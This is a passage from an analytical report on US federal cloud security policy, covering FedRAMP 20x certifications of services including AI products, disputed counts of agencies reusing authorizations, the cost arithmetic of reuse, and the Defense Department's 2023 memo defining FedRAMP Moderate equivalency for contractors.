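FedRAMP issued the first full 20x certifications, all Class A, in August 2026, more than 17 months after 20x was announced. In early November, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company with a full Class C certification, the counterpart of Moderate. In *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, Will (2026) counted the certifications that existed then. Those labeled "pilot" predate the Consolidated Rules.

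| Class | Nearest old level | 20x certifications, early November 2026 | AI products among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 7 | None named |
| B | Low | 12 pilot | Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | 1 full, about 14 pilot | Perplexity (full), OpenAI's ChatGPT (pilot) |
| D | High | None | None |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including one from Anthropic. AI companies had a head start because in August 2025 FedRAMP published criteria for prioritizing AI services, and two weeks later it put ChatGPT on the priority list. Perplexity's certification made its enterprise product available to GSA and the Department of Agriculture.

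For an AI product, like any other, the certification covers the security of the service, such as who can log in, what the provider logs, and how it protects data in transit. It is not evidence that the model's answers are accurate or that the model would refuse a dangerous request. An agency choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini can learn from the Marketplace how well each company protects data, but it needs another source to compare how the models behave.

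The pilot certifications are also provisional, which a reader who sees only the label "Class C" could miss. FedRAMP first gave them 12 months. In July 2026 it removed that limit and required holders to show progress toward the full rules at quarterly meetings or lose the certification (FedRAMP, 2026). Since October 21 the Marketplace has publicly marked them as pilots. FedRAMP says agencies already use these products widely but acknowledges that it lacks the data to show this, and in July it stopped showing reuse figures to the public.

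FedRAMP is phasing out Rev5. It will stop accepting sponsored applications on June 11, 2027, and intends to become the only issuer of initial certifications, according to its guidance for sponsors (FedRAMP). Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least December 31, 2028, unless FedRAMP receives other instructions. On December 1, 2026, it published a further notice, which FedRAMP (2026) summarizes as "closing out all outstanding FedRAMP Rev5 Certifications" during the fourth phase of 20x. In its May plan, FedRAMP had scheduled that phase for October 2026 to March 2027. "Outstanding" probably refers to applications still in progress, since existing certifications are due to stay active after that phase ends.

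Providers that need Class D have the least time, because FedRAMP did not propose requirements for a Class D pilot until October 2026, eight months before Rev5 closes to newcomers.

### Whether a sponsor's absence matters

Officials who hesitated to trust a sponsor's package may be even less willing to trust a 20x package that nobody in their position has signed. A sponsoring agency put its own data into the service, questioned the engineers, and had an official who would answer for a failure. With a 20x certification, agency B may be the first agency with anything at stake.

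The history of the Joint Authorization Board suggests that the signature matters less than this implies. The board's provisional authorizations were not risk acceptances either, yet on average more agencies relied on each of them than on each sponsored authorization. The board preferred popular services, which may explain much of that gap, but agencies did not refuse packages just because no sponsor had accepted the risk. The board offered close review by security staff from three large departments, and FedRAMP's office would have to match that for thousands of services.

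FedRAMP answers that evidence from a running system is better than documents that were accurate when written. It has a good case on the age of the evidence. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which directs cyber defense for civilian agencies, ordered agencies to fix flaws according to how exposed and exploitable those flaws are. FedRAMP concluded that the monthly scans most Rev5 services still ran were "insufficient" for this. It made new rules for finding and reporting flaws mandatory for every certified service from December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. FedRAMP also told Rev5 providers to expect to supply more automated assurance, in its *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026).

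A simpler test the following month gave the argument some support. FedRAMP emailed the security contact for every certified service and asked for a reply within a week. It got answers for 652 services, or 99 percent. The providers of the other ten, seven of them Class C, did not respond to repeated messages, even after FedRAMP asked their agency customers to help. FedRAMP threatened to revoke their certifications. The test showed only whether providers answered email and did not measure the security of the 652 services. But the ten providers were unreachable even though they had agency customers, and a review of their original packages would not have revealed the problem.

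Live evidence is less useful for judging a system's design. An automated check can confirm every hour that disks are encrypted even if the provider stores the keys insecurely. Under 20x, noticing such flaws is mainly up to an assessor, whom the provider usually pays, and then FedRAMP's reviewers. Young anticipated this problem. She wanted FedRAMP to examine complex architectures and encryption, and allowed it to commission, at any point, "red team" assessments, in which experts attack a service as an adversary would. Using that power regularly would reassure agency B more than another stream of indicators would.

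Someone also has to read live evidence. A sponsoring agency at least read the package once, but an agency that did not keep up with monthly reports will not necessarily keep up with a constant feed. In June 2026, GAO recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services, according to *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026).

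GovRAMP, a relying party outside the federal government, has already signaled that 20x alone does not meet its needs. Its *Framework Harmonization Working Group* took comments until December 4, 2026, on a "20x Delta Assessment," an additional check to bring a 20x certification into line with GovRAMP's requirements, which are based on the NIST controls. This is sensible because it would test only the difference and accept the rest. However, a provider selling to both federal and state agencies could face a second assessment that 20x was supposed to prevent.

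On balance, the worry is justified for Class A, where the only independent testing may be a commercial audit of uncertain quality, and for pilot certifications that have yet to meet the full rules. It is much less justified for a full Class C certification, where a recognized assessor has tested the service and the evidence is more recent than anything a sponsor used to pass on. But only one such certification existed in early November, so it is too early to know how agencies will treat them. Cost is equally hard to judge, because in February 2026 FedRAMP dropped a proposal to make providers report their assessment costs.

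### The law expires in 2027

Under the Act, sections 3607 to 3616 of title 44 expire on December 23, 2027, five years after enactment, according to the text on FedRAMP's site. MeriTalk (2026) puts the expiry at the end of fiscal year 2027, which would be September 30, but the statute gives the later date.

James Walkinshaw, the Democrat who succeeded Connolly in his Virginia seat, told an industry conference in July 2026 that members of both parties on the House Oversight Committee were working on a draft reauthorization. He wanted the new law to give FedRAMP's office the means to hire and keep technical staff, and to make what happens between a certification and an agency's ATO more visible. He said that counting certifications was not the point, and worried that FedRAMP would certify services quickly but agencies would fail to adopt them because of unfamiliarity with 20x or "lack of enthusiasm."

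FedRAMP could probably survive if the Act lapsed. OMB ran it by memorandum for eleven years, and the Act did not change OMB's powers under the information security law. However, the presumption of adequacy and the duty to explain why a package is deficient would lose their statutory force. Both could continue as OMB policy, but OMB's lawyers told GAO in 2019 that OMB had no mechanism to make agencies comply with its previous policy.

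## How often agencies rely on each other's authorizations: the counts from 2017 to 2026

Congress has until December 2027 to renew the FedRAMP Authorization Act, and members may want to know how often agencies rely on one another's authorizations. Two sets of figures disagree. By one count, agencies had used each authorized service about five times by April 2023. By the other, they had reused each provider's work about fifteen times, probably by 2022.

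### The published counts

The lower figures come from GAO, which used records from FedRAMP's office to count the authorizations in use at the 24 largest agencies. Its count includes a sponsor's first ATO as well as the later ones.

FedRAMP counts only reuses. It gave an early total in *Do Once, Use Many* (2020), an article encouraging agencies to reuse packages. The House's version of the FedRAMP Authorization Act cites a later total from GSA. *FedRAMP Saw More Reused Cloud Security Packages in Fiscal 2021* (Edwards, 2021) and *FedRAMP Reports Over 4K Reused Cloud Security Packages in FY 2022* (Edwards, 2022) reported totals for September 30, the end of each fiscal year. Executive Gov and MeriTalk quoted two more totals from talks by Brian Conrad, then FedRAMP's acting director. The spring 2026 figures below are rough sums of the counts FedRAMP showed for individual products in its Marketplace.

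| Date | Source | What it counts | Count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | GAO | Authorizations in use at 24 agencies | 390 | |
| July 2019 | GAO | The same | 926 | |
| May 2020 | FedRAMP | Reuses | Over 1,500 | About 8 for each of 180 products |
| September 2020 | Edwards | Reuses | 1,971 | |
| September 2021 | House FedRAMP bill | Reuses | Over 2,700 | About 11 for each of 239 providers |
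| September 2021 | Edwards | Reuses | 2,864 | |
| Undated, probably 2022 | Executive Gov | Reuses | Over 4,100 | About 15 for each of 276 companies |
| Undated, probably late 2022 | MeriTalk | Reuses | 4,607 | |
| April 2023 | GAO | Authorizations in use at 24 agencies | 1,478 | About 5 for each of 300 services |
| Spring 2026 | FedRAMP | Authorizations at all agencies | About 2,700 | About 5 for each authorized product |
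| Spring 2026 | FedRAMP | Reuses | Over 10,000 | About 20 for each authorized product |

Edwards's figures, 1,971 reused packages one year and 2,864 the next, must be running totals, although the 2021 article appears to present them as separate yearly counts. As yearly counts they would add up to 4,835, more than the 4,607 that Conrad later gave as the total since the program began. Conrad also said that his total was 60 percent higher than the previous year's, which fits 2,864 and places his talk around the end of fiscal 2022.

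Agencies' use of FedRAMP was increasing, as GAO said, but more slowly than before. The 24 agencies added 536 authorizations in the 25 months to July 2019, or about 21 a month. Over the next 45 months they added 552, or about 12 a month. FedRAMP's reuse total more than doubled in two of those years, from 1,971 to 4,607.

### Why the two series differ

Some of the gap arises because GAO and the FedRAMP Marketplace counted different agencies. GAO left out the many small agencies. The Marketplace also counts parts of a department separately, so the Defense Information Systems Agency has its own page, with 52 authorizations. If two bureaus of one department authorize the same service, FedRAMP may record two uses where an outsider would count one.

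The spring 2026 listing suggests a larger cause. For many products, the number of reuses is one less than the number of authorizations, as one would expect if every authorization after the first counts as a reuse. GovDelivery, a service for sending public notices, had 45 authorizations and 44 reuses, and Cisco's Webex had 40 and 39. But some products had far more reuses than authorizations. Amazon's AWS GovCloud, which rents out computing power, had 83 authorizations and 1,158 reuses. The login service Okta had 39 and 656, and PagerDuty, which alerts engineers to outages, had 1 and 64.

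If only one authorization exists for PagerDuty, agencies cannot have reused it 64 times by signing ATOs for it. The most likely explanation is that FedRAMP also counted indirect reuse, where an agency authorizes a service that depends on PagerDuty. FedRAMP tracked these dependencies, since each product's Marketplace page had a "Dependent Products" tab until late 2026.

Suppose agency B's document-storage service runs on AWS and uses Okta for logins. B's official signs one ATO, but FedRAMP could record three reuses, one each for the storage service, AWS and Okta. In the spring listing, reuses outnumber authorizations by more than three to one, so well over two-thirds of the reuses must be something other than an agency's own ATO for the product.

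Indirect reuse still saves money, because without AWS's package the storage company would have had to pay someone to assess the data centers underneath its product. But indirect reuse is weak evidence that agencies trust one another. B's official decided only whether to accept the storage service, and probably had no practical way to accept it while rejecting AWS. Authorizations better measure how often an official chose to rely on someone else's assessment.

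By that measure, the average stayed at about five for each service between 2023 and 2026. The presumption of adequacy became law in December 2022 and should have made each package easier to reuse, so the flat average is slightly discouraging, but it is far from proof that the law failed. The 2026 figure covers more agencies, which should raise the average, but it also includes many new products that had little time to attract a second customer, which would lower it.

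A FedRAMP policy memorandum gives a third answer, that agencies have reused authorizations "hundreds of times across over 300 offerings." Even GAO's count is higher, since subtracting one first authorization for each of the 300 services leaves nearly 1,200 reuses at the largest agencies alone.

### Why none of the counts is an acceptance rate

In April 2023, 24 agencies and 300 services made 7,200 possible pairings of an agency with a service. The agencies were using 1,478 authorizations, about a fifth of that number. The true share is lower if GAO counted some services more than once within a department.

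Many products in the Marketplace do one narrow job, such as managing electric-vehicle chargers or matching medical graduates with hospitals. NASA has no reason to authorize the matching service, however good its security package is. The figure therefore does not mean that agencies are rejecting four services out of five, and a fifth might even be high for a catalogue with so many specialized products.

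An acceptance rate would need a different denominator, the number of times an agency wanted a service that another agency had already authorized. Nobody publishes that number, or how many of those agencies accepted the package as it was, demanded new tests or gave up.

Without this information, the same count is compatible with very different histories. If a service has five authorizations, it may be that only five agencies wanted it, and four of them read the first one's package and signed within a month. Twenty agencies could also have wanted it and fifteen given up. Or the four later agencies may have repeated every test before signing, and FedRAMP would still have recorded four reuses. The complaints about repeated reviews in the 2019 testimony are therefore consistent with Anil Cheriyan's average of eight reuses per product, and with every total published since.

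GAO could not find the missing denominator in other government data. OMB had asked agencies how many cloud services they used, but some apparently counted differently from others, and some did not name the services. GAO judged the totals for all cloud services and for those outside FedRAMP too unreliable to publish.

### Who uses the authorizations

Use is concentrated in a few agencies. In April 2023, six of the 24 agencies were using 100 or more authorizations each, so together they accounted for at least two-fifths of the total. Five were using between 50 and 99 each, and the other thirteen were using fewer than 50 each.

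The differences are just as wide among smaller offices. In 2026, NIST had 34 authorizations, the inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had nine, and the cyber defense agency CISA had four. These counts are a poor guide to how much each office uses the cloud, because an office may use services that its parent department has authorized, and it may also not have sent FedRAMP its authorization letters.

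Reuse varies even more across products than across agencies. By a rough tally, ten products, most of them from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other large companies, accounted for more than half of all reuses in the spring 2026 listing. About 200 products had one authorization and no reuse.

One of the 200 was a data-protection product from Virtru. If it is the product that took 20 months and $1.6 million to authorize, Virtru spent that time and money on one agency's ATO. Some of the others were too new to have found a second customer. Still, the average of five per product hides the many providers whose authorizations have so far been used by only one agency, despite the principle of "do once, use many times."

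### What a reuse saves

The main argument for reuse is that it saves money, but the cost data are as incomplete as the counts. GAO asked six agencies what they had spent on sponsoring services between 2020 and 2022. The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimated about $18,000 for each of its two services, and VA about $380,000 for each of its 27. The Treasury's estimates went as high as $706,000. The Department of Labor had not tracked its costs.

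VA's reviews probably did not take twenty times as much work as the SBA's. The agencies used different methods and counted different costs, and GAO did not verify their answers. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, for example, included the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the service. VA multiplied average hours by an average labor rate and applied the result to all 27.

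Eight providers reported costs ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million, about $12.4 million in total. Four of them left out their own labor, and three included the cost of rebuilding their systems to meet federal requirements. A provider pays for rebuilding once, however many agencies repeat the tests, so counting it would overstate the savings from avoiding repeat tests.

GAO's figures are all for first authorizations. GAO did not collect data on what a second agency spends, which is needed to calculate the savings from reuse. A hypothetical example shows how much the savings depend on that spending.

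Suppose five agencies use a service, which is about the average. The first review costs $700,000, of which the sponsoring agency spends $200,000 on staff time and the provider spends $500,000 on an assessor and paperwork, not counting any rebuilding. If each of the other four agencies started from scratch, the total would be $3.5 million. The table compares this with two kinds of reuse, in which each later review costs either one-tenth or nine-tenths as much as the first.

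| | Every agency starts from nothing | Later reviews cost a tenth | Later reviews cost nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each later review | $700,000 | $70,000 | $630,000 |
| Total for five agencies | $3.5 million | $980,000 | $3.22 million |
| Saved | Nothing | $2.52 million (72%) | $280,000 (8%) |
| Reuses FedRAMP would count | Not applicable | 4 | 4 |

The savings differ by a factor of nine even though the reuse count is the same. In general, if *n* agencies use a service and each later review costs a fraction *r* of the first, the share saved is (1 − *r*) × (*n* − 1) / *n*. The dollar amounts cancel out, so the disagreement between VA's and the SBA's estimates affects the amount of money involved but not the percentages.

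Under this formula, more reuses cannot make up for repeated work. If later reviews cost nine-tenths as much as the first, the government and its suppliers save at most 10 percent, even on a service with 83 authorizations. If later reviews cost one-tenth as much, two agencies are enough to save 45 percent. If only one agency uses a service, *n* is 1 and reuse saves nothing, as was the case for those 200 or so products in spring 2026.

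There is little evidence about the value of *r*. It was presumably close to zero for the 120 Defense Department authorizations that, according to Jack Wilmer's 2019 testimony to Congress, required no additional work by the department, though this was the department's own account of its efficiency. The company in Gerry Connolly's story, which had to start again at the Pentagon, is at the other extreme. The typical case is probably nearer the low end, since a second agency can at least read the existing test results, but no published figure confirms this.

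### The figures FedRAMP no longer shows

On July 17, 2026, FedRAMP removed reuse figures from the filters, labels, counts and tables on its public Marketplace. FedRAMP says it still tracks the figures internally "for reporting and analysis." It gave no reason for the removal in either notice.

The public can still see on a product's page how many ATO letters FedRAMP has received for it, including the first, and can sort the catalogue by that number. For a service with an agency sponsor, subtracting one gives the number of agencies that came after the sponsor. Because indirect reuse inflated the old totals so much, the remaining figure is arguably less misleading. Outsiders can no longer see how much the rest of the catalogue depends on a service such as AWS or Okta. The redesigned Marketplace has also stopped naming the agency that first authorized a product, so officials can no longer look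 there to see whose judgment they would be relying on.

The count of letters misses any agency that forgets to send one. Products on the newer 20x route may show how serious this is. In the spring 2026 listing, every 20x product, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government, had exactly one authorization and no reuses. Yet in the November blog post quoted by Will, FedRAMP described wide use of the 20x pilot products, but said it "unfortunately lacks the necessary data" to demonstrate this in the Marketplace.

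Both statements could be true if agencies are using the products without sending letters. In that case, the Marketplace is missing much of the recent activity, and readers can't check FedRAMP's claim of wide use because it is not based on the records FedRAMP publishes.

### What data would settle the matter

The missing record would follow each attempt at reuse from beginning to end. For every agency that asks to see a package, it would give the date of the request, whether the agency signed an ATO, and the reason if it did not. The reason is essential because an agency that runs out of money or prefers a competitor's features has not rejected the assessment, and counting it as a refusal would make agencies look more distrustful than they are.

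For agencies that did sign, the record would list which controls they retested, what extra evidence they requested, and how many hours their staff and the provider's staff spent. Dividing those hours by the hours the first authorization took would give a fair estimate of *r*.

FedRAMP could assemble part of this. Under its older reuse guide, agencies file a request before they see a package, and the ATO letters show which agencies then signed. The preview rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) would add a third source, because they require agencies to send an email when they ask a provider for extra information. FedRAMP evidently regards repeated reviews as a continuing risk, since its guidance for the older Rev5 route also warns agencies not to turn "routine reuse" into a new assessment of the provider. If FedRAMP published a yearly count of the emails beside the number of new ATOs, outsiders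 could estimate how often agencies asked for more information. The estimate would be too low, because the agencies most inclined to repeat the work may also be the most reluctant to report it.

Costs are harder to obtain. In 2024 GAO recommended that OMB tell agencies to track what they spend on sponsoring an authorization, but the recommendation did not cover spending on reuse. Agencies must already send FedRAMP a letter for every ATO, so the simplest remedy would be to add two lines to it, one for the hours the review took and one for any controls the agency retested.

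## 2016–2024: how the Defense Department defined FedRAMP equivalency for contractors

FedRAMP's counts leave out defense contractors, whose duties come from their contracts rather than from an ATO. The relevant clause for the machine shop that keeps CUI drawings of aircraft brackets in a commercial cloud account is 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's purchasing rules. Since 2016, the clause has required contractors to ensure that their cloud providers meet security requirements "equivalent" to FedRAMP's Moderate baseline. The department did not define "equivalent" in detail until December 2023.

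### What the clause requires

The cloud requirement applies when a contractor uses an outside provider to store, process or transmit covered defense information, the clause's term for CUI in defense contracts. The provider must also support the contractor's duties under paragraphs (c) to (g) of the clause after a cyber incident. Nearly every defense contract contains the clause, but the final rule in the Federal Register (2016) exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products.

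Inside Government Contracts (2017), a law firm's blog, explains that the department applies different standards to different uses of a cloud. If the shop ran a parts database on the department's behalf, the department's own cloud security guide would apply. If it kept the drawings on its own servers, it would have to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements for companies that hold CUI. FedRAMP Moderate would apply only if the shop rented cloud space from another company.

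DoD's *Cyber DFARS FAQs* (2020) explains why the department did not also apply the 110 requirements to rented clouds. NIST had not written those requirements with outside cloud providers in mind. It had also left out automation and availability requirements so that companies of every size could comply, an allowance that cloud providers do not need. Several providers also already sold services that met the Moderate baseline.

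### Seven years without a definition

The same FAQs let contractors use a service that FedRAMP had not approved if the provider met the same set of requirements and could "demonstrate to the contractor" that the service was equivalent. Contractors could check this the way they would check any other purchase. The department did not list the documents that would demonstrate equivalence or ask for an independent test.

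The department had left this option open because contractors could not always use a FedRAMP-authorized service. At first, some providers kept contractors off their FedRAMP services because the authorization was for government customers. By 2020 the department thought this was no longer much of a problem. But many contractors also used engineering software that FedRAMP had never assessed because no agency had any reason to buy it.

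Providers interpreted "equivalent" loosely. According to Techvera, a technology services company, some based the claim on a SOC 2 audit, an ISO 27001 certificate or their own statement that their controls "aligned with" the baseline, and assessors rarely objected. Secureframe's *FedRAMP Equivalency for CMMC* (2026) describes contractors who assumed that a provider's claim was enough. Both companies sell compliance services and benefit from portraying earlier practice as lax, but their accounts are consistent with the department's own FAQs, which set no stricter standard. Other claims had stronger support. Microsoft says in its *DFARS overview* that an accredited independent assessor attested that its Azure cloud met the clause's applicable requirements.

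An unfounded claim of equivalency could also make the contractor's own security look better than it was. When the department scored a contractor against the 110 requirements, it assumed that any service "authorized at FedRAMP moderate or equivalent" met them, except for settings the customer controlled. The contractor could therefore get credit for safeguards that no one had checked.

David McKeown, the department's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that its Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), which inspects contractors' security, eventually found that the meaning of equivalency was unclear. In Federal News Network's *DoD’s new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers*, Grant Schneider, a former federal chief information security officer, said he would "love to know" whether a particular incident had prompted the department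 to act. The department does not seem to have named one.

### What the December 2023 memo requires

On December 21, 2023, McKeown signed a memorandum defining Moderate equivalency for cloud services, and the department made it public in January 2024.

The memo exempts services that have a FedRAMP authorization at Moderate or High. A contractor can use one without checking the baseline controls again, according to *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors*, a summary by the consulting firm Ankura. Services that have only started the FedRAMP process or are authorized at Low do not qualify.

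Even with the exemption, the shop still has to check that the provider will cooperate after an incident. If its drawings fall under export controls, it may also need a cloud that keeps data in the United States and is run only by US persons, which most commercial FedRAMP services did not guarantee in 2020.

Every other service must achieve "100 percent compliance" with the latest Moderate baseline. Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Moderate Equivalency for Cloud Service Providers Explained* (2024) puts the baseline at 323 controls, two fewer than in 2019. An independent assessor recognized by FedRAMP must test them, so a provider can no longer vouch for its own compliance. The provider must then give the contractor a body of evidence with the same four parts as a traditional security package. The contents below combine the list in *FedRAMP Memo*, a guide by the consulting firm Summit 7,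 with DIBCAC's checklist.

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| System security plan | Security policies and procedures; a user guide; rules of behavior for users; a worksheet on how strongly the service verifies identities; plans for outages, incidents and changes to the system; a summary of who implements each control; the system's impact level; a chart showing which staff duties the provider keeps separate; the laws that apply; an inventory of equipment and software |
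| Security assessment plan | The test procedure for each control; the plan for penetration testing, in which the assessor tries to break in; the assessor's own documents, such as its sampling method and the agreed limits of the test |
| Security assessment report | The assessor's results; a table of the risks it found; scans of databases, servers and web pages; penetration test reports; supporting evidence |
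| Remediation plan (POA&M) | The strategy for monitoring the service, and monthly summaries of the results |

A provider that already sells to the government would recognize nearly all of this. Schneider expected the demand for full compliance to cause trouble, but he did not think the paperwork would be especially hard to produce.

The assessor has to return every year to validate the provider's monthly scans, along with a new penetration test. *No Longer Cloudy* (2024), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the yearly assessment as confirmation that the service still complies with the clause.

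The list includes a remediation plan, although the memo does not allow one for anything the assessor finds. The provider must correct every such gap, and the assessor must confirm the correction. The memo does allow "operational" remediation plans for problems that did not come from the assessment. Ignyte, a compliance company that also offers assessments, takes these to be gaps that the provider itself identifies while running the service. NDIA's *DFARS 7012 FedRAMP Equivalency*, a slide deck from a defense industry association, likewise marks the plan "continuous monitoring only."

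### What the contractor answers for

Under the memo, the contractor "acts as approver" for its own use of the service. It must validate the body of evidence and give its assessors the customer responsibility matrix.

Contractors have had this responsibility since 2016, under a clause that requires them to "require and ensure" equivalent security. The department confirmed in its FAQs that the prime contractor was responsible even when the provider was not a subcontractor. Ignyte is therefore wrong to describe the responsibility as new and to say that the burden used to fall on the provider. The memo changed what a contractor had to show, which made it much harder to meet the responsibility by relying on the provider's word.

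The contractor is also responsible for reporting a breach of the cloud service to the department, and must do so within 72 hours of discovering it. It must submit any malicious software it finds, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, give the department access for forensic work, and help assess the damage. Because the provider holds most of what the contractor needs for this, the memo requires the contractor to confirm that the provider has an incident response plan, make sure the provider follows it, and get the provider to notify the contractor of incidents.

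These terms can be difficult to obtain from an ordinary commercial cloud provider. The law firm Covington (2017) noted that the department could not waive its right to physical access to a provider's data centers, because a statute grants it. The department said it would not normally need access if the provider had preserved images of its systems. A large provider with thousands of other customers in the same data center may still be reluctant to agree, and a small contractor has little power to persuade it.

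Raj Iyer, a former chief information officer of the Army, defended putting one company, the contractor, in charge. He told Federal News Network that in the early days of cloud computing "there was a lot of finger-pointing" after something went wrong, and that the department now knew whom to hold responsible. Iyer had moved to ServiceNow, a cloud provider, but his point is sound because the department has a contract with the contractor and usually has none with the contractor's cloud provider.

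A contractor that gets this wrong could lose money. According to Ankura, the department announced in 2022 that it might withhold payments, decline to extend contracts or terminate them over cybersecurity failures. The Justice Department had also begun using the False Claims Act against contractors that misstated their security. The act penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money.

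DIBCAC reviews the evidence when it assesses the contractor. The Defense Contract Management Agency's *DIBCAC Body of Evidence (BOE) Review Checklist* (2024) lists each document, with one column to mark it as reviewed and another for its file name. A company representative then attests that the service "meets the intent of the memo," a looser phrase than 100 percent compliance. The checklist has no space for the reviewer's opinion of a document, so a completed checklist alone is better evidence that the documents exist than that the service is secure.

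The form ends with a template letter in which DIBCAC determines that the service meets the memo's definition of equivalency. This letter is the closest that equivalency comes to a government approval, but DIBCAC does not accept the risk of using the service. The template does not specify whether a second contractor may rely on the letter.

### Two services with the same three gaps

The rule on remediation plans makes an equivalent service meet a stricter test than an authorized one. In a hypothetical case, two services store engineering drawings. An agency sponsors the first for a FedRAMP authorization. The second sells only to manufacturers and wants to be equivalent. The same assessor tests both and finds the same three gaps:

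1. The provider has missed its yearly exercise for responding to incidents.
2. One group of servers does not send its logs to the provider's security team.
3. A database program has a minor flaw that its manufacturer has not yet fixed.

The first provider's remediation plan lists each gap with a date for fixing it. The agency's authorizing official decides the risk is tolerable and signs the ATO. Ignyte says a provider in this position has 180 days to close the gaps. Once FedRAMP lists the service as authorized, the machine shop can store its drawings there without reading the package, even though all three gaps may still be open.

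The second provider holds the exercise, redirects the logs and pays the assessor to confirm both corrections, which takes a month. It cannot fix the database program itself, so it must wait for the manufacturer to do so or switch to another one. The shop cannot use the service for its drawings until the assessor closes the third gap.

Now suppose the provider switches programs and the service qualifies. A month later, the provider's own scan finds a minor flaw in the new program. This time the provider can keep operating with an operational remediation plan, even if the flaw is as serious as the earlier one, because the provider found it rather than the assessor. The rule at least gives providers a reason to look for problems before the assessor arrives. It is less clear what should happen if the flaw is still open at the next annual assessment.

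The shop's own servers make the comparison odder still. The department's FAQs acknowledged that no organization meets every requirement all the time, and gave the example of a security patch that invalidates the government's approval of an encryption program until NIST tests the new version. A contractor could count as having implemented the 110 requirements if it wrote down which ones it had not yet met and how it would meet them. These were the rules for the same drawings when the memo came out:

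| Where the shop keeps the drawings | Standard | Gaps still open after an assessment | Who decides whether they are tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own servers | 110 requirements | Allowed, with a plan | The defense office that needs the brackets |
| An authorized cloud service | FedRAMP Moderate | Allowed, with a plan | The agency that authorizes the service |
| An equivalent cloud service | FedRAMP Moderate | Not allowed | Nobody |

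### Why the department allowed no gaps

The last column suggests the likely reason for the rule. When an authorized service has an open gap, a government official has agreed to accept the risk. According to FedRAMP's template for briefing agencies on test results, a provider needs the agency's approval even to lower a risk's rating because another safeguard reduces it. No government official accepts the risk for an equivalent service. The contractor approves its own use of the service, but the information belongs to the government, and the contractor has a commercial interest in deciding that a gap is harmless.

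McKeown himself cited a lack of staff. He told Federal News Network that the department did not have the capacity "to accept or track" remediation plans as FedRAMP did. Staff would have had to read each provider's plan, judge the gaps and check months later that the provider had closed them.

Tracking is the stronger part of that explanation. Agency A accepted the gaps in its document-storage service only for its own building-inspection reports. If the machine shop uses the same service for aircraft drawings, a defense official may not have accepted the risk to those drawings either. But an agency receives monthly reports on the authorized service, and FedRAMP can withdraw the authorization if the provider stops fixing problems. Nobody in government routinely monitors an equivalent service this way.

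A ban on open gaps is also easy to apply. A machine shop with twenty employees probably cannot judge whether a missing server log matters, but it can see whether the assessor has closed every item on a list. A rule that requires little expertise is useful because FedRAMP's office does not review the package, so the shop may be the first outsider to read the assessor's work.

This simplicity also gives the provider and its assessor a reason to describe a gap as closed, or to interpret a control so that the gap never appears in the report. The provider pays the assessor, and one open finding can keep the service off the market. An authorized provider, by contrast, can admit a weakness and still sell its service. A package with three honestly described gaps may well be more informative than one with none.

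### The objections

Schneider expected some organizations to have trouble reaching 100 percent and said that each would have to decide whether defense business was worth the investment. Ankura objected that the memo demanded a level of compliance that authorized services did not necessarily meet. It also worried that contractors might struggle to find compliant products, or that the extra cost would make licenses too expensive for some. Ignyte reported a complaint that the rules would drive out small providers and leave contractors more dependent on companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

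Iyer replied that defense companies had always known stricter rules were coming. He said the cost would help identify the companies that were serious about protecting the department's data, and that adversaries had learned to look for weaknesses in the supply chain. This is a good argument for independent testing, since a provider's unverified claims do little to protect aircraft drawings, but a much weaker one for requiring zero gaps. A small company that needs two more months to replace a database program may be serious about security, and Iyer did not explain why the department should accept the same gap in an authorized service.

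The department could have chosen a less severe rule. In February 2023 the DoD Inspector General reviewed commercial cloud services that the armed forces themselves used, and recommended that providers fix all vulnerabilities or document why the risk to the mission was low. The memo could have given equivalent services the same choice, with the assessor rating each gap and only minor gaps staying open for a fixed period. The department would then have needed staff to read the explanations, work that McKeown said it could not take on. Having the assessor enforce the time limit would have reduced that work, but the department would have relied even more on a company that the provider pays.

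In his interview, McKeown described a milder standard than the memo he had signed. He said the department had not meant that a service must satisfy every cybersecurity control "on the face of the earth." By his account, an assessor would check the service against the 110 requirements of NIST 800-171, the department would give credit for each one the service met, and the customer would handle the rest. He recalled one company that had not met all 110 and said the memo was supposed to help in such cases.

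This is hard to reconcile with the memo, which requires full compliance with the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, a longer list than the 110 requirements, and gives no partial credit. The customer also could not handle every shortfall. The machine shop can turn on stronger login checks for its own staff, but it cannot redirect the logs from the provider's servers or hold the provider's incident exercise. McKeown acknowledged the confusion and said his office would hold a call with industry within 30 to 45 days. A contractor that relied on the interview in the meantime would have taken a considerable risk, because DIBCAC's checklist cited the memo.

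The timing was another difficulty. Summit 7 told its clients that the memo took effect immediately. A contractor that had picked its provider in 2021 using the department's FAQs could find that its evidence no longer sufficed, even though the wording of the clause in its contract had not changed.

### Why a provider would choose equivalency

A provider that can get a FedRAMP authorization should therefore usually prefer it to equivalency. Ignyte agrees, because the two assessments are nearly the same and an authorized provider can start selling while it closes its gaps.

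Many providers cannot get a FedRAMP authorization, because until recently almost every route to one began with an agency that wanted the product. Ankura gives the example of software for designing parts and controlling the machines that make them. Aerospace companies depend on this software, but federal agencies buy little or none of it. In early 2024 the FedRAMP Marketplace listed 284 products, and many that contractors used were not among them.

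Even a product that agencies might like can struggle to get FedRAMP authorization. In a 2023 draft letter that GSA published, members of the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee wrote that agencies have to use FedRAMP services, but a service cannot become one "until an agency uses it." The Joint Authorization Board, on which McKeown sat, offered a way around this to only about 10 to 12 services a year.

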